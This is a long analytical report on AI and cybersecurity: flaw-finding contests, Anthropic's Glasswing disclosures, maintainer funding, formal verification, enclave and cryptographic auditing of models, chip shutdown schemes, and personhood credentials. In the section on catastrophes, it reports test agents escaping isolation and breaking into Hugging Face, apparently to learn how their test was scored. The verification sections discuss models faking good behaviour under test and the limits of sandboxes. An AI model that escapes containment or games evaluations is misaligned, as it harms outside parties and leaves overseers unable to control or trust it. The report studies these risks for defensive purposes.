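A test on real systems supports the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

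### What AI can now do for defenders

The best controlled evidence on defence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, automated systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code from real open-source projects, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that were already in the code and produced 11 repairs for them.

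All 11 of those repairs were to Java programs, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The teams repaired none of the six real flaws in C programs. C is an older language that most operating systems and much industrial equipment depend on. Six is a small sample, and the systems did repair planted flaws in C.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task understates the cost of a repair. It is an average over several kinds of successful task, some of which involved only proving that a flaw existed or assessing a bug report. Computing for the final cost $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different repairs of planted and real flaws, not counting the teams' salaries. That would still be a low price for repairing a dangerous flaw in a popular library.

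The teams then looked for flaws in software that people actually use. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid them $830,000 in prizes, an average of $10,000 per flaw. Operators of critical infrastructure were harder to reach. Theori, the team in third place, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators thought their own staff were good enough, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission.

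### How many reported flaws have people repaired?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. It invited about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI started similar programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

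Companies fixed many flaws in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Customers of a separate Anthropic product used a weaker model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But open-source maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

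The next table compares Anthropic's count for open-source software in May, as the Atlantic Council gave it, with the count in November.

| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In spring, Anthropic reported about 25 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about 1.5. Between late May and November, it reported around 21 a day and they repaired about three. Maintainers doubled their pace, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. This comparison is rough because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Some of the newest reports are also still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get.

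Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a lower count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. After he removed duplicates and withdrawn entries from Anthropic's public register, only 217 of the remaining 5,276 flaws, or 4 per cent, were marked as fixed. The higher figure of 629 may include repairs that maintainers made without a public announcement, which outsiders would struggle to confirm. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust its data without releasing the details. On either count, maintainers have fixed a small minority of the flaws, and the fixes protect only the people who install them.

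Many reports also turn out to be wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws. His time is the scarce resource, and a false report can take as much of it as a real one.

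### Paying maintainers

Paid maintenance deals with this bottleneck directly. OpenSSL, the encryption library that had the Heartbleed flaw, used to receive about nine security messages a month and now gets roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). If each takes four hours, the work has grown from 36 hours a month to 280, or nearly two full-time jobs. At $150,000 per person, a donor could cover that for about $300,000 a year.

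The larger commercial pledges cost more per person. IBM and Red Hat announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers, or $250,000 per engineer, and the software company Chainguard pledged $50 million and 100 engineers. These figures come from company announcements, and the firms will probably start with software their customers use. A philanthropist would add more by funding important libraries that no company has adopted, some of which have no maintainer.

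Paying for bug reports is a worse use of money now that AI can produce them easily. Stenberg ended curl's rewards for them in January 2026 after a flood of poor submissions. Google stopped accepting new reports under its open-source reward programme on 1 October, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* (2026).

Expert audits are useful, but they cover only one version of a program and can miss flaws. In TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans*, a security company's technology chief wrote that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that specialists had examined for decades. A funder should pay for an audit only if someone will have time to fix what it finds.

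### Rewriting code in safer languages

Some programming languages can prevent a class of flaws in how programs use memory. A program in C may read or write past the end of the memory set aside for it, as OpenSSL did with Heartbleed, or keep using memory it has already released. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs, and checks while it runs catch most of the rest.

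These errors are common. Anthropic lists about 95 public records of flaws found by its models, and roughly two-thirds are memory errors of these two kinds. Their share of all flaws may be lower, since memory errors often crash a program, which makes them easy to confirm.

But rewriting is slow. Suppose a library has 100,000 lines of C and a programmer can replace and test 50 lines a day. The work would take one person 2,000 working days, or about nine years, and cost around $1.8 million at $200,000 a year. AI can speed up the writing, but someone still has to check that the new version behaves like the old one in every way its users depend on. It makes sense to start with small components that handle data from strangers, such as the code that opens an image or reads a network message.

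Switching to a safer language doesn't prevent mistakes in logic. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library checked certificates wrongly, and the same mistake is possible in Rust. Rust also lets programmers turn off some of its protections, usually to work with older code, and one of the memory errors on Anthropic's list is in a Rust file. A safer language also wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who put the backdoor in on purpose.

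### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification can also rule out mistakes in logic. In 2009, Australian researchers proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, matched its specification. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At $200,000 per person-year, that would be $4 million, or about $460 per line. Few libraries could justify that cost, and maintainers would have to update the proof whenever they changed the code.

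In May 2026 Buterin argued that AI could change this by writing the proofs. Inabinet's *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* lists Arklib, a project to build a fully verified version of one kind of zero-knowledge proof, among his examples. If the AI makes a reasoning mistake, the proof will normally fail the mechanical check.

The specification is a harder problem. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of numbers and specifies only that the result must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification also has to require that the result contain exactly the numbers that went in, and perhaps that the program finish within a certain time. This is easy to get right for sorting a list, but nobody has written down everything a web browser should and shouldn't do.

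Buterin acknowledges that proofs can rest on unstated assumptions or overlook flaws in hardware and neighbouring systems. He also expects AI to produce a lot of poorly understood code, so the total amount of insecure software could grow even as the best programs improve. The method therefore suits small components with a clear purpose, such as encryption, file formats and software that isolates programs from one another. In the XZ case, a proof covering the finished package could have exposed the backdoor, but only if someone other than Jia Tan controlled the specification.

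### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an advantage on each side and concluded that there is no general answer to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them, and can put several barriers in an attacker's way. Attackers choose the target and the time, and may need only one success. Estimates of the cost of an attack differ by a factor of up to a million.

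Finding most of the flaws in a library may not be enough. Suppose it has 20 serious flaws and its maintainers have a 90 per cent chance of finding and repairing each one. On average two remain, and the chance that none remains is only 12 per cent. If the maintainers' chance of repairing each flaw rises to 99 per cent, the chance that none remains is 82 per cent. A clean-up can therefore do little to stop a determined attacker until it is nearly complete. However, the remaining flaws would be the hardest to find, so an attacker with the same AI as the maintainers might miss them too.

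This favours defence more for old, stable code, where each repair permanently removes a flaw, than for software that changes every week. Buterin's optimism about cybersecurity is more convincing for a compression library than for a company's whole network, where much of the danger comes from weak passwords, forgotten servers and insecure settings.

Access matters as well as ability. The first Glasswing partners were mostly organizations with good security teams. Lohn points out that smaller organizations can't afford large teams or the most talented defenders. Cybersecurity Dive quotes an engineer's estimate that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model without realizing it and get little useful information. The systems from DARPA's contest are free and much cheaper to run, but someone still has to install them and act on the results.

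Early access also doesn't last long. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Another open model did worse, so the lag varies. If maintainers take three to five months to get a repair to users, a single round of repairs could take up most of a seven-month lead.

Fixing shared libraries is the best way around this inequality. A village clinic will never hire someone to run Mythos Preview, but it benefits when a paid maintainer fixes the library inside its booking system and the supplier sends out an automatic update. It doesn't get the fix if the supplier has gone out of business. The case for philanthropy is therefore strongest for widely used libraries whose fixes reach users automatically.

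### Which catastrophes could this prevent?

An attack on infrastructure is the most obvious catastrophe that more secure open-source software might prevent. Teams from DARPA's contest found flaws in software that starts up many small devices, and flaws in Linux that could have let hackers cripple equipment common in power and water systems. Operators often can't update such equipment, so it has to be secure before they install it. That favours safer programming languages and formal proofs over later repairs. Even a long blackout would probably kill far fewer people than an engineered pandemic, but Lohn notes that cyberattacks can in principle lead to disasters in almost every other field, for example if an attacker disabled hospitals during an outbreak.

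More secure software could also make it harder to steal a model's weights, which a thief could misuse as freely as those of an open model. AI developers can pay for their own security teams, but their servers depend on the same Linux code as everyone else's, and Anthropic's list includes Linux flaws that let ordinary users gain more control than they should have. Fixing such flaws would not stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights. And if open models catch up within about seven months, a thief gets those capabilities only that much sooner, though seven months could be decisive during a fast takeoff.

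A third danger is an AI agent that enters outside systems without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

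The case shows that AI systems can attack an outside company for an aim as ordinary as a better test score, although nobody died and the agents were not trying to take over the world. More secure software could help protect both the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain the agents) and the systems of the company they attack. But fixing a library helps only if the agents would otherwise have exploited a flaw in it, not if they use a stolen password or an insecure setting.

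AI developers can sandbox agents with runc and Firecracker, two open-source programs that cloud companies use to keep customers' software separate from the rest of a machine. Anthropic's list includes flaws in both. These programs are small compared with a whole operating system, have a clear purpose and protect against both human attackers and misaligned AI. For a funder concerned with catastrophic AI risk, securing them is a better use of money than securing most popular libraries.

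### When operators already trust the AI

Secure software does what authorized users tell it to. If a power company lets an AI agent operate its switches, the agent can cause a blackout without exploiting any flaw. An AI that manages a laboratory's computers and has permission to copy the model weights can likewise steal them without exploiting a flaw. The company can limit what the agent may do and require a person to approve dangerous actions, but it has to choose those limits, and it will be tempted to loosen them if the AI has worked well for a year.

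Maintainers may also be tempted to rely on AI this way, since someone with 70 security reports a month has good reason to let an AI write the repairs and then approve them. A misaligned AI that did both would have the kind of access that Jia Tan took fourteen months to gain, possibly in thousands of projects at once. Grants for AI tools could make this more likely if the tools replace human reviewers, so a funder should pay for people who can check the AI's changes and write the specifications themselves.

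## Can cryptography help outsiders check what AI developers do?

Cryptography can already help with some checks. In August 2026, Google announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its private models on questions Google couldn't see. Proving that a particular mid-sized model produced a particular answer now costs a few cents. These methods show which software ran, but not whether a model is safe, and they can't find a data centre that its owner has kept secret.

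### What each side wants to hide

An outside auditor needs to question a model, and sometimes to inspect its internals or training data. The developer has reasons to refuse. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, customers' conversations are private, and the code that runs the model efficiently is a trade secret. Evaluators also have reasons to keep their test questions from the developer. The questions can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score then means little. Some questions, such as those that probe a model's knowledge of nerve agents, are also dangerous to circulate.

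Evaluators usually send their questions through the developer's ordinary interface, under a contract that forbids the developer from keeping them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue that a contract can't rule out accidents. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. They know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret.

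Rival governments face a harder version of this problem. A treaty limiting AI training would need checks, but neither side would want the other's engineers inside a data centre that also does military work.

In 2020 Andrew Trask, who founded OpenMined, and others proposed a framework called structured transparency, which starts from the question of who should learn what, and for which purpose. It covers five tasks: hiding the inputs during a calculation, limiting what the output reveals, checking that the inputs are genuine, checking that the output came from the agreed calculation, and deciding who may change the rules. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many documents in a training set mention a certain pathogen. The regulator needs the number and good reason to believe it, but not the documents. An enclave can hide the documents and show that the counting program ran correctly, but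 it can't show that the developer loaded the real training set.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has tried something similar with OpenMined, using PySyft to let outsiders investigate a language model's private training data. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### A test inside a secure enclave

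PySyft coordinates the work between the developer and the evaluator. Trask and his co-authors describe a procedure with seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the test questions and the scoring code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and compares it with the expected one.
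4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each party sends its real files and code to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, apart from any passages the owner has blacked out, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties have agreed should get them. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

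The signed fingerprint covers everything from the firmware to PySyft, since each layer of software takes the fingerprint of the next before starting it. But a fingerprint only shows that some fixed program is running. Someone has to compile the published source code and get a bit-for-bit identical file to confirm which program it is. Anyone can do this, so one honest person who gets a different file can expose a substitution. Each party also sends the enclave a fresh random number to include in its signed report, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report.

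The blacked-out code could secretly send the test questions to the developer, so PySyft's companion tool, syft-restrict, checks that this code calls only functions on an approved list. These functions can add or multiply numbers, for example, but can't send anything over a network.

Hidden code could still leak information through the results if the developer receives them. A score rounded to a whole percentage can reveal very little, because it has only 101 possible values, but a full transcript could reveal the whole test. The parties therefore need to agree on what form the results take and who receives them.

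Both sides must still trust the chip maker and the cloud company not to work together against them. Both sides also depend on the hardware having no flaws and on the lowest layers of the chip's software, which the manufacturer keeps secret.

### The pilots

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed the 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Computation and file transfers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, though the test data had only five rows.

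The first tests of a private model came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let two outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a light version of Google's main model. The nonprofit AVERI used reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. These questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Only AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers in its test, and its staff judged the answers.

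The technical report gives no scores. The pilots are therefore evidence that the procedure works, but they say nothing about whether Gemini is safe.

They also required more trust in Google than the full design would. Google ran the model with proprietary code that AVERI couldn't fully inspect, and the team judged that replacing it would take too much engineering. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build needs Google's private signing keys. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud, and used its own service to check and sign the attestation, so AVERI had to rely on the company whose access the enclave was meant to restrict. Using another company's cloud or an independent attestation service would remove part of this conflict.

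The computing overhead is less than 5 per cent, and Trask and colleagues regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Larger models will add technical problems. The pilot needed only one graphics chip (GPU), but a model with trillions of parameters would have to run across many enclaves at once, and the timing of messages between them could leak information. Grants can help solve these kinds of problems, and OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving's support with taking the work from early prototypes to this pilot.

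The report also speculates that enclaves could help contain a dangerous AI during tests, because if the AI altered its sandbox, the sandbox would no longer match the attested fingerprint and the enclave would halt. This seems too optimistic, because the fingerprint describes software as it loads, so an AI that took over a program already running in memory might go unnoticed.

A more ordinary weakness is that a developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell a different one. An enclave can record a fingerprint of the weights it tested, but customers then need evidence that the same weights are answering them. Microsoft already offers a service that could provide this evidence. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy that anyone can check, stating which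 versions of the model and its instructions are approved.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof can show that a product runs the same model that was tested, without relying on special hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer then proves that the committed model produces exactly that text from the given prompt and source of randomness.

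Checking the proof has to be much easier than repeating the original calculation. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and in 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check such a product. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random pair of numbers, say 1 and 3. Multiplying the second table by this pair gives (23, 31), and multiplying the first table by that gives (85, 193). Multiplying the claimed answer by the same pair also gives (85, 193), so the claim passes. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 196 and the check would have failed.

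This check saves little work with such small tables. But for tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion steps, while the check takes about 300 million. Modern systems use a more elaborate test called sumcheck, in which the checker needs only a few values tied to the developer's commitment.

The calculation also has to be exactly repeatable. Ordinary AI software rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds the numbers, so the same model can give slightly different answers on different machines. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids this by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted version of one model chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original in 86.3 per cent of cases. Converted versions of two others scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.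 The proofs would cover what customers use only if the developer sold the converted version.

### What does a proof cost?

The first entries in the table below show how long proofs took for small models. *ZKTorch* (2025) took ten minutes for GPT-2, and *Jolt Atlas* (2026) took 14 seconds on a laptop for a model nearly 500 times smaller. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for zkLLM, an earlier system that also hides the weights. The last entries come from Solberg, who also describes FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic.

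| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | nanoGPT | 0.25 million | 14 seconds | – | *Jolt Atlas* |
| ZKTorch | GPT-2 | 117 million | 599 seconds | – | *ZKTorch* |
| zkLLM | Language models | Up to 13 billion | About 15 minutes | – | Anchuri and colleagues |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Solberg |
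| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | Solberg |

These figures come from different machines and the proofs cover different things, so they are only roughly comparable. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports about 25 minutes for 32 layers of zkLLM in another configuration. FlashProve normally checks only the token that follows each stretch of text, whereas Sable checks a whole reply.

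Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. A proof for a frontier model would cost more, but how much more depends on the model's size, which developers seldom publish. Sable and FlashProve both need two to three seconds of GPU time per 4,096 tokens for each billion parameters a token uses. If a frontier model uses 200 billion parameters per token, proving an answer of that length would take eight to ten minutes on one GPU and cost about 40 cents. It would cost about 10 cents with 50 billion parameters and about a dollar with 500 billion.

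The 40-cent estimate is extrapolated from smaller models and could easily be too low. Many large models are divided into "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. Sable handles this design 6 to 11 times less efficiently than FlashProve, which would raise the estimate to between $2 and $4. Long answers also cost more to prove, because the computation for each token depends on all the earlier ones. A proof for an AI agent that works through 100,000 tokens would cost at least $10.

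An auditor could afford proofs for a test with 1,000 questions. At 40 cents each, they would cost about $400, far less than the evaluators' salaries. Proving every answer a company sells would be less practical, since a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer.

Random checks would be much cheaper. If a company commits to each of a million answers and an auditor then demands proofs for 1,000 picked at random, the computing bill rises by about 5 per cent. If the company secretly used another model for 1 per cent of the answers, its chance of escaping detection would be about 1 in 23,000. If it did so for just one answer, it would escape 99.9 per cent of the time. Random checks therefore work well against routine cheating, but would probably miss a single answer that helped someone build a weapon.

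Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that requires even less computation, for auditors who only want to know whether the company used a substantially different model. The company commits to all the intermediate numbers in the calculation. The auditor picks one output number at random, checks that it follows from the numbers feeding into it, then picks one of those and repeats the check until reaching the input. The company needs only milliseconds to prepare the evidence, instead of minutes. The method detected every substitution they tried, but it doesn't check every step, so a more sophisticated substitution might go undetected. It also reveals some of the model's inner workings.

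Keeping the weights secret is still difficult. Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides them, but each commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes these limits by using fresh random masking for every proof, but it needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for Llama 4 Maverick.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (December 2025) called such proofs infeasible for conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model, because users expect a reply in less than a second. The proofs are still too slow for conversations, but an auditor can wait ten minutes for one.

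### What a proof leaves open

A developer could prove that a model passed a test by committing to the weights, receiving the questions, and returning the answers with proofs. It couldn't adjust the model after seeing the questions, because the weights would no longer match the commitment. But the evaluator would need new questions for the next test, since the developer would have seen the old ones. An enclave can keep both the questions and the weights secret, so it suits repeated tests better.

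Neither method can make a poor test informative. If the questions miss a dangerous ability, a valid proof will show only that the model passed the test. A misaligned AI might also recognize the test and behave well until it is deployed, and the proof would still be valid. Proofs are most useful when evaluators know what to look for and mainly doubt the developer's honesty, and much less useful when nobody, including the developer, understands what the model might do.

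### Can outsiders verify a limit on computing?

A treaty might forbid training runs above a certain size. The owner of a data centre could prove what its declared runs did, but inspectors would also need to know whether it had hidden any others.

Suppose a site has 10,000 AI chips, which could do 300,000 chip-days of work in a 30-day month. If the owner's proofs account for 240,000, the remaining 60,000 could be idle time or a secret training run. Someone also has to count the chips, because the proofs can't rule out more chips in another building.

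Proofs of training are less developed than proofs of single answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it estimates proving times by adding up measurements of individual operations. If proofs of training had Sable's overhead, a complete proof of a $100 million run would cost over $4 billion. A practical scheme would have to prove a random sample of the work or rely on the chips to record it.

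### Chips that need permission to run

Buterin's proposed cut of 90 to 99 per cent in computing power, lasting one or two years, would apply to everyone, not just one company or country. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

In his scheme, every industrial AI chip would have a secure component that lets it run only if it receives signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Any one of the three could stop the chips by refusing to sign. Consumer hardware, such as laptops, would be exempt.

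The same signatures would work on every chip, so the three bodies couldn't keep one country's chips running while shutting down another's. They might still secretly give signatures to a favoured government. To prevent this, Buterin suggests the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where everyone else could copy them.

The scheme would take years to become effective, because existing chips don't have the component. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, all new chips have the component, and no old ones wear out. The old chips' share would take about three years and four months to fall below 10 per cent, and more than six and a half years to fall below 1 per cent. Governments would have to agree to the scheme well before they needed it, because if they waited for a warning sign, most of the world's chips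 would keep running.

Accidental shutdowns are another danger. If each body independently signed on time in 99.9 per cent of weeks, there would still be a 14 per cent chance each year that at least one missed a deadline and stopped the world's AI hardware, which hospitals and power companies might by then depend on. A grace period would reduce this risk but would also delay a deliberate pause. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make accidents rarer, but no single body could then stop the chips in an emergency.

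Owners could also tamper with the hardware. Unlike a remote hacker, a government could take thousands of chips apart in its own laboratories, and it would need to find only one way to defeat the lock on the rest. A country with its own advanced chip factory could leave the component out. The lock might therefore stop only the chips of the more cooperative countries.

Buterin wants to use the pause to build defences, but equal treatment means defenders would also lose nearly all their industrial AI chips. They could still install air filters and replace old software, but with little help from AI. An AI that had already stolen enough computing power to run on exempt hardware would be less affected.

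### Proofs, enclaves, inspectors and whistleblowers

Human sources can reveal things that cryptography can't. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group disclosed the uranium enrichment site at Natanz, which Iran had not declared to international inspectors. Seals and cameras at declared sites would not have detected it. A data centre is easier to spot than a laboratory because it needs so much electricity, but its owner could still lie about what the chips inside are doing.

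| Method | Cost | Readiness | Whom or what outsiders must trust | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Over 40 times the original computing in Sable | Prototypes on open models | The mathematics and the checking software | Undeclared work |
| Secure enclave | Less than 5 per cent more computing, plus staff time for approval | Pilots with one private model | Chip makers, cloud companies and attestation services | Hardware flaws and undeclared work |
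| Inspection | Salaries, travel and disruption for the owner | Decades of nuclear experience, but AI would need new agreements | The inspectors' skill and independence | Secret sites and software that looks harmless |
| Whistleblowers | Legal help and lost careers | Available now | The informant's evidence | Faults that no insider notices or dares to report |

Inspectors are the best way to count chips, and enclaves or proofs can then check what those chips did. Whistleblowers can reveal a hidden site or a manager who told staff to weaken a test, but they take personal risks that cryptography doesn't require. Until 2024, for instance, departing employees risked losing their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company.

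Enclaves are closer to regular use than cryptographic proofs, are cheap to run, and can hide the test from the developer. Proofs are more valuable between rival states, which may refuse to trust a chip designed in the other's territory. A government could check the other side's proof with software it wrote itself, without having to trust the machine that produced the proof.

### The cryptography scare of December 2026

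All these methods except human testimony assume that an attacker can't break the underlying cryptography. AI has made that less certain. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results that its unreleased Claude models helped find. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the security of lattice cryptography depends on how hard certain points are to find.

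One paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that the US government adopted in 2024 to withstand quantum computers. The algorithm is faster than earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic still considers both standards among the strongest available, but has less long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose extra patterns make them efficient. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices without those patterns.

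The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, agreed that the attack posed no practical threat. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least 10^301 quantum operations. But the panel expected the attack to improve. It recommended combining systems based on different mathematics, so that one discovery wouldn't break them all, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

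Much of the dispute was about how the news came out. An Anthropic engineer had linked to the panel's website the day before, which set off speculation that AI had broken widely used encryption. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, said the affair had scared people for no reason.

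On 2 December, US security agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. A US official said this warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official wouldn't name the companies, and the agencies haven't said which weaknesses the companies found. The reassurance about Anthropic's papers therefore doesn't show how serious the other discoveries are.

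The published result matters most for fully homomorphic encryption. According to The Block's *'Don't rush anything'* (2026), Buterin warned in October that AI could seriously weaken lattice systems within two years. After Anthropic's papers appeared, he said the attack affected the mathematics behind efficient schemes such as BFV and CKKS, but not the much slower GSW. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* adds that he called for research into alternatives, at least as a backup.

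Some auditing tools are more exposed than others. Sable and FlashProve base their commitments on hash functions, which produce digital fingerprints of data and aren't affected by this attack. zkLLM uses elliptic curves, so someone who could break those might forge a proof. Enclave chips also generally sign their attestations with elliptic-curve methods, so someone who forged a signature could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave.

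A later break in the cryptography would do more damage to secrets than to completed checks. A proof that an auditor verified before anyone could forge one would still be good evidence. But the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A spy who recorded a model's encrypted weights on their way to an enclave might be able to decrypt them years later. Developers who use enclaves for audits should therefore start by encrypting those transfers with both old and quantum-resistant methods, and can replace the signatures afterwards.

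## Does decentralized identity protect against dangerous AI?

Decentralized identity offers only a little protection against dangerous AI, mainly against attacks that need many fake accounts. Digital credentials could make it much more expensive for one person, or one AI, to pose as many people. But a government or a rich group could rent real people's credentials, and no credential protects people from an AI they know is an AI and trust anyway.

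### How a personhood credential works

Websites used to keep bots out with puzzles such as distorted letters, which AI can now solve. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed relying instead on two things AI cannot do: appear somewhere in person, and break modern cryptography. (The discoveries of December 2026 make the second assumption a little less safe.) A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. One possible design has five steps:

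1. A person shows an issuer, such as a government office, that they are real, for example by bringing a passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given them a credential.
2. The person's phone picks a secret number. The issuer signs a disguised version of it, so it never sees the number itself.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone combines the secret number with the site's name to make a pseudonym.
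4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a number the issuer signed. The site opens an account if the pseudonym is new.
5. The credential expires after a while and the person has to renew it, which limits the use of stolen or sold credentials.

The small numbers from the Schnorr example show why this allows only one account per site. Suppose the secret is 7, a forum's number is 4 and a dating site's is 9. The phone raises the site's number to the seventh power modulo 23, which gives 8 for the forum and 4 for the dating site. If the person tries to open a second account on the forum, the phone can only produce 8, and the forum rejects it. With numbers of realistic size, the two sites couldn't tell that their pseudonyms belong to the same person, even if they compared records with the issuer.

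A site could allow three accounts per person instead of one. Either way, someone it bans can't keep coming back under new names. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so that no single organization decides who counts as a person online.

### What companies and governments have built

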